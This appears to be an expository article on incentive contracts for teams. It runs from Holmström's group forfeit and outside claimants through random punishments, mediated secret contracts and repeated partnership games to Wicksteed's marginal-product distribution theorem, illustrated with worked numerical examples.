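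## Group penalties and the outside claimant

Holmström's theorem applies only to teams that divide exactly what they produce among their members. A team that drops this condition can get efficient effort without identifying who shirked, by punishing every member whenever output falls short.

Holmström proposed a group forfeit of this kind in 1982. Suppose Ada and Ben switch from the greenhouse to the kind of work in the second example above, where output is the sum of their efforts and an effort of a costs a²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each, which produces an output of 2. Under the forfeit, each of them gets 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise.

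If Ben works at 1, Ada can do the same and finish with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Any smaller effort leaves output below 2 and earns her nothing, so if she shirks, her best choice is to do no work and finish with 0. She therefore works at 1, and Ben reasons the same way. Cutting her effort to 0.9 would still save her 0.095, but she would now lose 1, compared with 0.05 under equal shares.

Zero effort from both is also an equilibrium. If Ben does nothing, Ada needs an effort of 2 to reach the target, which would cost her 2 for a reward of 1. There are also unequal equilibria. If Ada works at 1.4 and Ben at 0.6, they reach the target and neither gains by doing less, but the surplus is 0.84 instead of 1. So the forfeit gives people a reason to work efficiently only if they expect their partners to do so.

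### Who takes the forfeited output

Suppose output comes to 1.9. The contract tells Ada and Ben to throw it away, but both would rather cancel the contract and take 0.95 each. If they expect to do that, they are back to equal shares and an effort of 0.5. Holmström proposes promising the forfeited output to an outsider, who does no work in the team and has a strong reason to refuse a new deal. Carla could be this outsider. She would not have to watch anyone, unlike Alchian and Demsetz's monitor. Rasmusen describes such a manager as an agent of the workers rather than their boss.

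An outsider can also pay out more than the team produces. *Anti-Sharing* (Kirstein and Cooter, 2003) proposes paying every member the whole output minus a fixed fee. Ada then gains a full unit for each unit she adds, so she sets her effort at 1 whatever Ben does, and the equilibrium with no effort disappears. With a fee of 1, Ada and Ben each get 2 − 1 = 1. Carla receives the output of 2 and fees of 2, pays out 4, and breaks even.

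With n members, an output of x and a fee of F, Carla is left with

x + nF − nx = nF − (n − 1)x.

When output falls by one unit, the outside claimant has one unit less to sell but pays one unit less to each of the n team members, so she gains n − 1 units. In a team of ten, she gains 9 units for every unit the team fails to produce.

### Paying a member to shirk

Carla could therefore profit by paying Ben to stop working. Output would fall from 2 to 1, Carla would gain 1, and Ada would lose 1. Ben would lose 1 in pay but save 0.5 in effort, so any bribe between 0.5 and 1 would leave both him and Carla better off.

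Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, raised this objection against Holmström's forfeit, where a much smaller lapse is enough. If Ben works at 0.9, output is 1.9 and Carla takes all of it. She can pay Ben 1.2, more than the 1 he would have earned honestly, and keep 0.7, while Ada gets nothing for her work. Eswaran and Kotwal cited the danger of such deals to explain why firms spend money on supervision when a forfeit would cost almost nothing to run. 鵜野 (2024), in *階層組織の失敗*, a Japanese review of the dispute, points out that hiring another outsider to keep Carla honest may not help, because the new outsider could make secret deals too.

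The review also reports a similar worry about a group bonus that the chemical company Du Pont offered its fibres staff in 1988. Staff would lose the bonus if the division made less than 80 per cent of its profit target. A union representative asked how anyone would check whether the division had met its target, and said workers feared that managers would write down assets to wipe out the profit. Managers who keep the accounts could avoid paying bonuses this way without bribing anyone.

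In *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking* (1989), Martin Gaynor replied with a payment scheme for the outsider that removes the incentive to cheat. He also set out when cheating is possible. As 鵜野 explains his argument, the members can see the output and dismiss the outsider after a shortfall. No member would shirk alone under the forfeit, so a shortfall shows that somebody made a deal. Carla earns nothing from the forfeit in a good year, so for the threat of dismissal to work, the members would have to make the job worth more to her than one crop gained by cheating.

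Andolfatto and Nosal (1997), in *Optimal Team Contracts*, argue that the objection fails if each party to a secret deal must want to carry out its side, as Holmström's contract requires. The bribe above probably fails this test. If Carla pays Ben in advance, he can keep the money, work as usual and collect his normal reward too. If she promises to pay him afterwards, she will already have the output and no reason to give him any of it, and Ben probably can't sue her. People who deal with each other repeatedly may trust one another enough to overcome this, so the reply is strongest for a team that works together only once.

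Whether adding an outsider helps also depends on how much side deals can influence. *Third-Party Budget Breakers and Side-Contracting in Team Production* considers contracts under which members submit reports and their pay depends on everyone's reports. If side deals can change how members behave when they report, adding an outsider does not help.

### A team member as the claimant

For a team with no outsider it trusts, *Sharing and Anti-Sharing in Teams* (Kirstein and Cooter, 2006) gives the claimant's role to one of the members. That member receives the output and the fees and pays each of the others the value of the whole output.

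That member stops working. An extra unit of output brings the claimant one unit and costs n − 1 units in payments, so effort never pays. The others work efficiently, given that one of them is idle. In the example where output is the sum of efforts, the surplus compares with equal shares as follows:

| Members | Efficient surplus | Surplus under equal shares | Surplus with an idle claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
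| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.95 | 4.5 |

In a team of two, making one member an idle claimant loses half the workforce, which is worse than having both members slack under equal shares. With three or more members, the idle claimant is worth having, and the advantage grows with team size because equal shares weaken everyone's effort while the claimant's idleness wastes only one person's. With three members, a fee of about 1.17 leaves each of them with 0.33, so no one prefers one role to the other.

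The arrangement works badly when members depend on one another. If Ada sat idle in the greenhouse, Ben's careful work would yield a surplus of £50, less than the £200 they get when both are careless. Kirstein and Cooter note that an idle claimant reduces output to zero if production requires some effort from everyone. They suggest giving the role to the least productive member, counting that person's effect on everyone else's productivity. In teams of three or more, the claimant still gains n − 2 for each unit of output lost, and so has the same motive as Carla to pay someone to shirk.

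### Random punishments

Rasmusen's scapegoat contract needs no outside claimant, because one randomly chosen member pays a fine to the others, who also share the output. Under his massacre contract, one randomly chosen member instead receives all the output, plus a fine from each of the others. With two members, the contracts are identical.

The massacre works with less risk aversion. Take three members who each get 1 for an effort of 1, which leaves them with 0.5 after the cost of the work. Suppose each can lose at most 2, and values any money above the usual 1 at only 80 per cent of its face value. This is a mild form of risk aversion, since gains count for slightly less than losses. If the other two work properly, the most tempting way to shirk is to cut effort to about 0.27, which brings output down to 2.27:

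| Contract | Members who pay | What they end up with | Members who collect | What they end up with | Value of shirking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scapegoat | 1 | −2 | 2 | 2.13 each | 0.57 |
| Massacre | 2 | −2 each | 1 | 6.27 | 0.37 |

The average payment is 0.76 under both contracts, but the possible payments are much further apart under the massacre. A member does better by shirking than by working honestly under the scapegoat contract, but worse under the massacre. To deter shirking here, members must be able to lose a little over 3 under the scapegoat contract, but only a little over 1 under the massacre.

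Rasmusen proves that, for teams of identical members, the massacre can sustain efficient effort if any balanced contract can. Because the budget balances, a shirker's average payment cannot fall below an equal share of the reduced output, so a contract can deter shirking further only by making the payment riskier. The massacre is the riskiest contract available because it puts as much probability as possible on the worst payment.

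Random punishment is also vulnerable to renegotiation, because after a shortfall but before the draw, every member would prefer to cancel the gamble and share the output. Rasmusen suggests holding the draw after people have worked but before they learn the output. Anyone who objects must have shirked, since the draw is harmless to a team that has met its target. Once the draw is over, the winners will block any attempt to change the terms. Andolfatto and Nosal reply that this relies on extreme assumptions about whether anyone could verify what individuals did when they tried to renegotiate. They argue that without those assumptions, efficient contracts with a balanced budget are not feasible, as Holmström had said.

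### Bad luck and limited wealth

In all these examples, a shortfall proves that somebody slacked. Now suppose the weather is as likely to lower output as to raise it. Under the forfeit, Ada and Ben will miss a target of 2 about half the time even when both work at 1. Each then expects a reward of 0.5 for work that costs 0.5, so neither gains anything by working. The contract could offer a bigger reward, but Carla would have to pay out more than the output in good years. Carla could also blame bad weather for a shortfall she had arranged, which weakens Gaynor's threat of dismissal.

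When luck affects output, the fixed fee works better if members are risk-neutral, since each still gains one unit for each unit added. But every member bears the full change in output. If a storm destroys 2 units in a team of ten, each member loses 2, for a total of 20, and the outsider gains 18. Random punishments work worst, because honest workers would sometimes pay the fines. Rasmusen concedes that accidents would do more damage under the massacre contract, which may therefore lose its advantage over the scapegoat contract.

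The schemes differ in how much wealth they require of members. The forfeit takes only the members' pay, so it can work with people who have no savings, provided they can afford an occasional season without income. The fixed fee can leave members in debt. If ten members each owe a fee of 9 when expected output is 10, an actual output of 8 leaves each of them 1 short. Random punishment works only if members can pay a large fine. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, mentions that contractors on San Francisco's BART railway had to put up performance bonds for the full value of their work, but he considers bonds impractical for poor workers.

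### A laboratory comparison

In *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, Nalbantian and Schotter (1997) tested several group schemes on 408 students at New York University. In most of the experiments, students worked in anonymous groups of six. In each of 25 rounds, every student secretly chose an effort e between 0 and 100 and gave up e²/100 points for it. The computer added up the six efforts, added a random number between −40 and 40, and multiplied the total by 1.5 to get the group's revenue. The efficient effort was 75 per student.

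Under equal revenue shares, a selfish student should choose an effort of 12.5 whatever the others do. Groups that began with this scheme averaged 34.9 in the first round and 18.6 in the last. They worked harder than the theory predicts, but the gap narrowed with experience, and they never came close to 75.

A forcing contract, the experimental version of Holmström's forfeit, shared the revenue only if it reached 675, the average for six people working at 75. Otherwise each student got 1.125 points. Efficient effort was an equilibrium, but even a group working at 75 would miss the target about half the time, so each member could expect only 3.5 points a round, compared with 17.2 from shirking under equal shares. Effort typically collapsed after a group missed the target enough times. Among groups that had played revenue sharing first, average effort in the final rounds was about 17 points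 lower under the forcing contract than under a bonus for beating the group's own past output, after adjusting for how the groups had started.

The forcing contract still did worse than competition between teams when Nalbantian and Schotter removed the random number or lowered the target, so bad luck cannot be the whole explanation. A more likely reason is that each student's reward depended on five others doing their part. Groups used to shirking under revenue sharing also worked less under later schemes than groups that started with those schemes, as one would expect if people choose among several equilibria by looking at what their partners did before.

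Competition between two groups worked best. The group with the higher output took 360 points from the other, and average effort was higher than under the forcing contract, with less variation between groups. Inspection worked only when it was frequent. Students earned 112.5 points unless an inspection caught them working below 75, which reduced their earnings to 18.75. With a 70 per cent chance of inspection, the median student chose the efficient effort, but with a 30 per cent chance most did almost nothing. Only 30 students took part in the inspection trials.

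### When the designer does not know the technology

The students could only choose a number. In a workplace, people competing for a prize might also hide a rival's tools. Dai and Toikka (2022), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, study a designer who knows only some of the things members can do and judges a contract by the worst result it could produce. The members know all their options, are risk-neutral and cannot receive negative pay.

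The 2017 version of *Robust Incentives for Teams* begins with two workers competing for a bonus. Suppose each has a trick that the designer has not thought of, such as stealing the other's output, which takes no effort and guarantees a win against an honest rival. Both will use it, so nothing gets made and the designer still pays the bonus. Dai and Toikka show that similar tricks can ruin any contract that leaves two members disagreeing about which of two results is better. To prevent this, everyone's pay has to rise and fall together in fixed proportions. If the budget must also balance, each member has to receive a fixed share of the output.

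Fixed shares still leave the free-rider problem, and Dai and Toikka calculate how bad it could get. Suppose Ada has a share α and her known way of working costs her c. She would switch to an effortless method even if it reduced output by almost c/α, because she bears only the fraction α of that loss. If every member might find such a method, the surplus that the designer can count on is

x − (c₁/α₁ + … + cₙ/αₙ),

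taking whichever known set of efforts makes this largest. With equal shares and an effort of a each, Ada and Ben's figure is 2a − 2a², which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when a is 0.5. They would achieve 0.75 if the designer already knew all their options. In the greenhouse, careful work by both scores £1,200 less £1,800, so fixed shares guarantee only the £200 that the neighbours get by being careless. Such a guarantee is deliberately pessimistic, and most teams should do better.

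Dai and Toikka also find that a linear contract gives the best profit guarantee to an outsider who keeps what is left. The group forfeit meets their condition for agreement among members, since Ada and Ben gain or lose together, but it puts both of them in conflict with Carla. If she instead keeps 10 per cent of the output and they take 45 per cent each, she loses money whenever output falls and has no reason to bribe anyone. Ada and Ben then each choose an effort of 0.45, for a surplus of 0.70, slightly less than the 0.75 they would reach by sharing all the output between themselves.

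## Contracts that identify who did not shirk

Group forfeits and random fines fall on members whether or not they worked. A team that balances its budget can be more selective, because any fine one member pays goes to another. Paying it to someone who may have shirked could reward shirking, but the team can safely pay it to a member who could not have caused the shortfall. The team can therefore deter shirking without knowing who shirked, as long as it can identify one member who did not.

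Suppose Dan joins Ada and Ben in a larger greenhouse, where the crop should sell for £1,800. A lapse by Ada or by Ben would lower the price to £1,100, and a lapse by Dan would lower it to £1,000. If the crop sells for £1,100, nobody can tell whether Ada or Ben was careless, but Dan must have done his part. The contract can fine both Ada and Ben and give the money to Dan, who cannot earn it by slacking because his lapse leads to a different price. If the crop sells for £1,000, Dan pays the other two. If the fines are large enough, nobody lapses, so nobody pays. However, Dan gains when Ada or Ben lapses, so he has the same motive as Carla, the outside claimant, to bribe one of them to lapse.

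### Perfect complements

Some teams need no fines, including those whose members' contributions are hardest to separate. Suppose Ada grows seedlings and Ben builds planters, and customers buy only a planter with a seedling in it. Output is the smaller of their two efforts, x = min(a₁, a₂). Economists call such inputs perfect complements and the technology Leontief. Output falls to zero if either partner stops working, so each partner's marginal contribution is the entire output.

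As before, let an effort of a cost a²/2. If both partners work at a, the surplus is a − a², which peaks at 0.25 when a = 1/2. Suppose they share the output equally and Ben works at 1/2. For any effort a up to 1/2, Ada ends up with a/2 − a²/2, which rises with a. Beyond 1/2, her extra seedlings would have no planters. She therefore works at 1/2, and so does Ben.

Holmström's theorem does not cover this team because it assumes that output rises smoothly whenever any one member works harder. Here a partner acting alone can lower output from the efficient level but cannot raise it. If Ada cuts her effort by a small amount ε, output falls by ε but she saves only about ε/2, since each extra planter needs work from both partners and the efficient effort takes both costs into account. The savings each partner could make this way add up to about ε, and a contract that balances the budget can reduce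 their combined pay by that much.

Under equal shares, every lower common effort is also an equilibrium. If Ben builds at 0.3, Ada has no reason to grow at more than 0.3, and the surplus stays at 0.21. At the lowest equilibrium, neither does anything. As with the group forfeit, the result depends on what the partners expect of each other.

The exact result also requires the inputs to be perfect complements. If a fine seedling can make up even slightly for a poor planter, output responds smoothly to each partner and the theorem applies again. But when the inputs are nearly perfect complements, a partner gains almost nothing by departing from 1/2, and a little goodwill might be enough to prevent it.

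### The condition for full efficiency

*Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships* (Legros and Matthews, 1993) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a partnership to sustain full efficiency when its output does not depend on luck. *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships* (Legros, 1989) sets out the reasoning, which adds up the members' incentives much as Border's proof does.

Take an output x that every member could bring about alone, member i by choosing aᵢ while the others work efficiently. Adding up the conditions that deter each member from doing so gives

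x* − [v₁(a₁*) + … + vₙ(aₙ*)] ≥ x − [v₁(a₁) + … + vₙ(aₙ)].

The left side is the efficient surplus. The right side combines the costs of several separate lapses, each of which would have produced x on its own, so it is not a surplus the team could ever have. The partnership can be efficient if the inequality holds for every such x. If at least one member could not have caused an output, that output imposes no restriction, because the contract can fine the others and pay that member.

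In the original greenhouse, either neighbour could bring the price down to £500 by doing no work. The right side of the condition is £500 and the left side is £300, so the condition fails. With seedlings and planters, either partner could bring output down to x by working at level x. The right side is then x − x², which never exceeds the efficient surplus of 0.25, so the condition holds.

Legros and Matthews find that almost all partnerships with a finite list of possible actions also meet the condition. The greenhouse fails it only because the two lapses lead to the same price. If Ben's carelessness led to £480 instead of £500, the neighbours could agree that Ada gets nothing at £500 and Ben gets nothing at £480, and both would be careful. But a few pounds' worth of hail damage would hide the difference. When members can adjust their effort finely, output may not identify who shirked even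 without random damage, because each member can usually choose a lapse that produces the same output as someone else's.

The same reasoning applies to Holmström's outside claimant. Legros points out that a manager who does no productive work cannot affect output the way a shirking worker does, and so can never be the one who shirked. He suggests that partners could take turns as manager.

### Idling on purpose

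Partners who can imitate each other's lapses may still get very close to efficiency if one of them occasionally does no work. Return to the team whose output is the sum of two efforts, where the efficient effort is 1 each and the efficient surplus is 1. Ben works at 1. Ada works at 1 in most seasons, but she idles with a probability of 0.01, and Ben does not know when. They share output as follows:

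- If x is at least 1, Ada gets (x − 1)²/2 and Ben gets the rest.
- If x is below 1, Ada takes all the output and Ben pays her a fine of 25.

When Ben works at 1, an effort of a from Ada brings output to 1 + a, and she receives a²/2, which equals the cost of her effort. Her net payoff is 0 whatever she does, so she is willing to idle one season in a hundred. She cannot collect the fine by idling, because Ben's work alone brings output to 1.

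If Ben works at 1, he ends up with 1 when Ada works and 0.5 when she idles, for an average of 0.995. If he cuts his effort to a, he ends up with 1 + a − a² when she works, which is 1.25 at an effort of 1/2. But if she idles that season, output at that effort is only 1/2, which Ada could not have caused by herself, so Ben pays the fine. The most he can get by cutting his effort is 0.986 on average, so he works at 1, and no harder, because extra effort would tire him without any gain.

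The surplus averages 0.995, compared with 0.75 under equal shares. All of it goes to Ben, who can pay Ada a fixed sum of about 0.5 before the season to make the deal fair. If Ada idles less often, the surplus is higher, but the fine has to be larger because Ben is less likely to be caught:

| Chance that Ada idles | Average surplus | Approximate fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.85 | None |
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.6 |
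| 1% | 0.995 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 249 |

In the top row, losing his share of the output is enough to deter Ben, so the scheme beats equal shares even if he has no savings. Legros and Matthews prove that a large class of partnerships can approach efficiency this way, limited only by how much the partners can pay. The large fine is only a threat, and the partners' actual payments in equilibrium stay moderate.

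The example in Legros's thesis uses the same output and costs but has both partners randomise. Mr 1 chooses between efforts of 0 and 1, Ms 2 chooses between 1 and 2, and each usually chooses 1. An output below 1 proves that Ms 2 did too little, and an output above 3 proves that Mr 1 did too much. In the simpler version above, Ada's pay always matches her costs, so the contract does not need a penalty for working too hard.

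The contract relies on Ada idling at exactly the right rate even though she gains nothing by it, which may seem odd. Legros suggests that a machine could draw the efforts at random and tell each partner only his or her own. He also offers an interpretation in which nobody randomises and the probabilities describe what each partner believes about the other. Ada has some reason to keep Ben unsure whether she will idle, because if she suspects him of slacking, she can idle and collect the fine. She would also refuse to cancel the fine afterwards, so the contract avoids the renegotiation problem that affects the group forfeit.

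Legros concludes that partnerships are no less efficient than firms with a separate owner, so economists need another explanation for why such firms exist. That conclusion goes too far for most real workplaces, because the partners in his model know that an output below 1 can only result from slacking. In a real workplace, a storm could produce the same output, and Ben would then owe 25 times what the partnership makes in a season even if he had been honest.

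### More than one output

A team may also be able to measure several things about what it produces. Marco Battaglini's *Joint Production in Teams* shows how many measures it needs. Let dᵢ be the number of separate dimensions of effort that member i controls, and let m be the number of outputs that everyone can observe. A rule that balances the budget, respects limits on what members can pay and leads to efficient effort generically exists if and only if

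(d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n − 1) < m.

If each member makes a single choice of how hard to work, the left side is n/(n − 1). For two members this is 2, so they need at least three outputs. For ten members it is 10/9, so two outputs are enough.

Counting equations shows why larger teams need fewer measures. For nobody to be provably innocent in a team of ten with two outputs, each member must be able to produce the same results by lapsing alone. The lapses of the other nine must each match the first member's on both outputs, which makes 18 equations. The members have only ten efforts to adjust, so they usually can't satisfy them all. In a team of two with two outputs, there are two equations and two efforts, and the partners may find a pair of lapses that look identical.

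The word "generically" excludes coincidences, some of which are common in practice. If ten people do the same job and only their total effort matters, the weight of the crop and its price both reflect that total, so the second measure doesn't help identify who shirked. A second measure helps when different people's lapses affect the measures differently, for example if poor watering reduces the weight and poor pruning reduces the sweetness. Battaglini's rule also discourages members from colluding, unlike the simple fines paid to Dan.

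Direct observation, like another output, can help identify who did not shirk. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, studies partnerships in which luck does not affect output and one partner observes some of the others and reports what they do. If that partner can observe even one colleague, a balanced rule can sustain efficient effort from everyone.

### Evidence when luck matters

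Luck rules out certain proof of innocence, but a team can still use evidence that points more towards one member than another. Suppose that a careful summer usually ends in a good crop, that Ada's carelessness tends to make the tomatoes small and that Ben's tends to make them rot:

| Who is careless | Good crop | Small tomatoes | Rotten tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Only Ada | 40% | 50% | 10% |
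| Only Ben | 40% | 10% | 50% |

Ada could agree to pay Ben £1,125 if the tomatoes are small, and Ben could agree to pay Ada £1,125 if they rot. When both are careful, each is as likely to pay as to receive, so the payments cancel out on average. If Ada becomes careless, her chance of paying rises by 40 percentage points, which costs her £450 on average. That equals what she saves by neglecting the work, and her share of the better crop gives her a further reason to be careful. The same is true for Ben. The budget balances after every crop, and the risk of having to pay because of bad luck does not make risk-neutral partners worse off.

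The method fails if the neighbours can tell only whether the crop was good or poor. Carelessness by either one raises the chance of a poor crop from 20 to 60 per cent, so a poor crop is equally strong evidence against both. Having Ada pay Ben after a poor crop would make her more careful and him less so.

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty*, give the general test. For each member, list the possible departures from the agreed effort and attach a non-negative weight to each. Then add up the resulting changes in the probability of each outcome. If some choice of weights gives every member the same total changes, the departures are indistinguishable as far as payments are concerned. A balanced contract can sustain the agreed efforts if and only if, for every such choice of weights, the members' weighted gains from departing add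 up to no more than zero. They also prove that any efficient set of actions that produces a non-negative surplus is within reach if the budget has to balance only on average, but then someone outside the team must cover the difference in bad years.

Legros and Matsushima (1991), in *Efficiency in partnerships*, show that when members can lose only limited amounts, efficiency depends on the average limit across the partnership rather than on each member's own limit. If Ada is too poor to pay £1,125, the contract can give her a fixed sum every year and deduct the payment from it. Ben would have to fund this sum, though, and he might not want to join on those terms.

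### Secret instructions

A mediator can create evidence that the output alone does not provide. Obara and Rahman (2006), in *Secret Contracts for Efficient Partnerships*, consider a team that sees only whether the result is good or bad. Suppose the chance of a good crop is 90 per cent if Ada and Ben both work, 50 per cent if one does and 10 per cent if neither does. A mediator gives each of them a private instruction. In 98 per cent of seasons, the mediator tells both to work, and no payments follow. In 1 per cent, the mediator tells Ada to work and Ben to idle, and in the other 1 per cent, the reverse. A partner who was told to idle pays the other a large sum if the crop is good. The mediator reveals the instructions after the harvest, so everyone knows which payments are due.

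Suppose the mediator tells Ben to idle. He obeys, because working would make a good crop more likely, and he has to pay if the crop is good. His disobedience cannot cause a bad crop, since he can disobey only by working. A bad crop is therefore evidence against Ada, and she loses the payment she would otherwise have received. She does not know when Ben has been told to idle, so she has to work whenever the mediator tells her to.

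The payment in this example has to be very large. When Ada is told to work, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that Ben is idle, and in that case her work raises the chance of a good crop by 40 percentage points. If the payment were her only reward for work that costs her £450, it would have to be about £111,000. Honest partners sometimes have to pay it, unlike the fine in the scheme where Ada idles. Each partner is as likely to receive the payment as to owe it, but few people would accept the gamble.

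Rahman and Obara (2010), in *Mediated Partnerships*, turn the idea into a general requirement. Every profitable deviation must be attributable, meaning that the group can behave in some way that statistically identifies someone as innocent. This behaviour can differ between deviations. A mediator helps by varying the instructions, so that one set reveals Ada's lapses and another reveals Ben's.

Secret contracts can also check a monitor. Obara and Rahman imagine a restaurant owner who hires someone to count the money in the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. On some nights she secretly removes money, and she pays him only if his report matches what she did, which he can learn only by counting. In the greenhouse, a mediator could occasionally tell Ben to be careless and pay Carla, the monitor, only if she reported it. Carla would then have less reason to skip monitoring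 or invent lapses.

These schemes depend on secrecy. If Ada and Ben can show each other their instructions, they will find that in 98 per cent of seasons the mediator's payments give neither of them a reason to work. Such contracts are therefore poorly suited to neighbours who talk every day. Obara and Rahman acknowledge that their contracts are vulnerable to collusion but do not model it formally.

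### Repeated partnerships

People who work together for years can use threats about their future dealings instead of fines, such as agreeing to stop cooperating after a bad result. Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, show that this can fail however patient the partners are, provided they care even slightly more about the present than the future. It can fail even though patient partners have more to lose when cooperation ends.

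Two partners each choose an effort, and their project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of the two efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Success gives each partner 1 and failure gives them nothing. An effort of a costs qa², where q is a fixed number. The partners play this game repeatedly and see only the successes and failures. When q is 2.8, the outcomes are as follows:

| | Effort by each | Chance of success | Payoff to each per period |
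|---|---|---|---|
| Playing once | 0.18 | 36% | 0.27 |
| Best repeated equilibrium | 0.50 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Efficient | 0.36 | 71% | 0.36 |

In the best repeated equilibrium, both partners work at 0.5 until the project fails, then switch permanently to the effort they would choose in a one-shot game. An effort of 0.5 is more than is efficient, but it ensures that the project fails only if somebody slacks. Radner and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives the partners a higher average payoff. For q between about 2.79 and 3, unequal divisions of the work do not reach efficiency either.

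A short calculation for equal partners shows why patience does not help. Let the discount factor δ be the weight on the future and 1 − δ the weight on the current period, so that δ is close to 1 for patient people. After a failure, each partner's average future payoff falls by D. A partner working at a who slacks slightly saves 2qa per unit of effort and loses 1 in current income, because success becomes less likely. The penalty has to cancel this gain, which requires

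δD = (1 − δ)(2qa − 1).

Even when both partners are honest, they fail with probability 1 − 2a and incur the penalty. If v is their average payoff and success lets them continue as before, then

v = (1 − δ)(2a − qa²) + δv − (1 − 2a)δD.

Substituting the required penalty and dividing by 1 − δ gives

v = 2a − qa² − (1 − 2a)(2qa − 1).

The discount factor cancels out. More patient partners can use a smaller penalty, but each period's work also counts for less in their total, so the loss from punishing honest failures stays the same relative to what they earn. At the efficient effort, the partners would gain 0.36 a period from the project and lose 0.29 through punishments, leaving 0.07. They would do better to play each period as if it were the last. At an effort of 0.5, honest partners never fail, so they lose nothing through punishments and keep 1 − q/4, or 0.30. On these figures, that equilibrium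 still requires a discount factor of at least about 0.982.

The loss disappears if the partners do not discount the future. Radner (1986), in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, proves that partners who care only about their long-run average payoff can sustain efficient effort. They can wait for a long record before judging anyone, since a punishment of any finite length does not change an average taken over infinitely many periods. Real partners discount the future, so this result is of limited practical use.

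How much repetition achieves also depends on how often honest work fails. *Optimal Sharing Rules in Repeated Partnerships* (Kobayashi, Ohta and Sekiguchi, 2008) derives a formula for the best payoff when partners can only work or shirk. Suppose success is worth £1,000 and has a probability of 90 per cent if both partners work, 40 per cent if one does and 10 per cent if neither does, and that working costs each partner who does it £280. The efficient surplus is £340. Partners who meet once can get at most £120, by having one of them do all the work and take all the money. By the formula, sufficiently patient partners can get at most £328. The remaining loss of £12 is small because partners who both work rarely fail.

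The partners can avoid the loss entirely only if the results distinguish between them. Radner and colleagues compare their example with a repeated relationship between an employer and one worker whose effort is hidden. After a bad result, the worker can receive less and the employer more, so no value is lost. When both sides' efforts are hidden and a failure is equal evidence against both, both have to be punished. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, accordingly attribute the inefficiency in the 1986 example to its having many possible efforts but only two outcomes.

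Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, state the condition under which patience does restore efficiency. The players must have some way of behaving such that, for any two of them, no deviation by one produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. Deviations include random ones, so Ben can match the probabilities produced by a small lapse of Ada's by committing a large lapse only some of the time. With two outcomes, he can nearly always do this. Typical games meet a version of the condition when they have enough possible outcomes relative to the players' actions, according to a blog summary, *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010). Randomising can also help because it increases the number of deviations that players can detect (*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, 2025).

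The example of tomatoes that can be small or rotten meets the condition. After a small crop, Ada could accept a lower share for the next few years instead of paying Ben £1,125, and Ben could do the same after a rotten one. Honest partners would still each have to take a lower share at times, but the other would receive the difference, so together they would lose nothing.

This works only if the partners are willing to treat each other unequally. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin point out that some models of price-fixing cartels show a permanent loss because their designers considered only equilibria in which every firm fares the same. The loss disappears once the firms can respond unequally to what they observe. Ada and Ben would suffer a similar loss if they insisted on equal shares every year, whatever the tomatoes looked like.

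## Paying each part its marginal product

The contracts described so far are meant to discourage shirking without working out how much each member contributed. In the 1890s, several economists tried to divide output according to each input's contribution. They argued that competition pays labour, land and machinery according to their marginal products. An input's marginal product is the change in output from a small change in that input. But payments calculated separately for each input may not add up to the total output.

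### Whether the payments add up

In *An Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws of Distribution*, Wicksteed (1894) set out to show that paying each input its marginal product uses up the whole output. If P is output and K is the amount of one input, each unit of that input earns dP/dK, so the input as a whole earns K × dP/dK. Wicksteed proved that these payments add up to P if production has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles the output.

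Flux (1894), in his *Review of Philip H. Wicksteed's Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws*, pointed out that a theorem of Euler's gives the result at once. Suppose that multiplying both inputs by k multiplies output by kʳ:

f(kA, kB) = kʳ f(A, B).

Differentiating both sides with respect to k and then setting k = 1 gives

A · ∂f/∂A + B · ∂f/∂B = r f(A, B).

The left side is the total of the payments. Under constant returns r is 1, so the total equals the output.

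Suppose Ada puts in 4 units of work, Ben puts in 9, and output is √(4 × 9) = 6. A little more work from Ada adds output at a rate of 0.75 per unit, so at that rate her 4 units earn 3. Ben's rate is 1/3, so his 9 units also earn 3, and the payments add up to the full output of 6. Now suppose output is 4 × 9 = 36. Ada's rate is 9 and Ben's is 4, so each of them earns 36. Doubling both inputs now quadruples the output, so r is 2 and the payments come to 72, twice the output.

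Both formulas describe team production in Alchian and Demsetz's sense, since extra work from Ada adds more output when Ben works more. Inseparable output therefore does not by itself stop marginal-product payments from adding up to total output, and whether they do depends on returns to scale.

Wicksteed accepted that his result fails for a monopolist, who has to lower the price to sell more. According to HET Website's *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution*, other economists thought constant returns were much rarer than he did. Vilfredo Pareto and Francis Edgeworth pointed to monopolies and to equipment that firms cannot buy in small pieces. Wicksteed later disowned his method of proof but not the proposition.

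Knut Wicksell replied that competition pushes firms towards constant returns. If marginal-product payments left a surplus, everyone would want to be the owner who keeps it, and rival owners would bid up wages until none remained. If the payments exceeded the output, everyone would want to be an employee, and wages would fall. This may hold for a whole industry, but two neighbours who share a greenhouse have no such competition to correct their payments.

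Another objection was that paying each part what the team would lose without it can take more than the team produces. In Friedrich von Wieser's 1889 example, three units of an input produce 10 together, and each would produce 3 elsewhere. If one unit is withdrawn, the other two produce 6 in total, a loss of 4. Paying each unit 4 would take 12, more than the 10 available. Edgeworth and others answered that marginal products concern very small changes. That answer works for hours and acres, which can be changed in small amounts, but a team deciding whether to keep Ben has to consider the effect of losing him entirely.

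### Why the scheme needs measured inputs

Wicksteed wanted each input counted in its own unit, such as ploughs or tons of manure. But in Holmström's problem, as Border states it, the members can observe only the team's total output. If that output was 6, Ada and Ben could have worked 4 and 9 units, 6 and 6, or 2 and 18.

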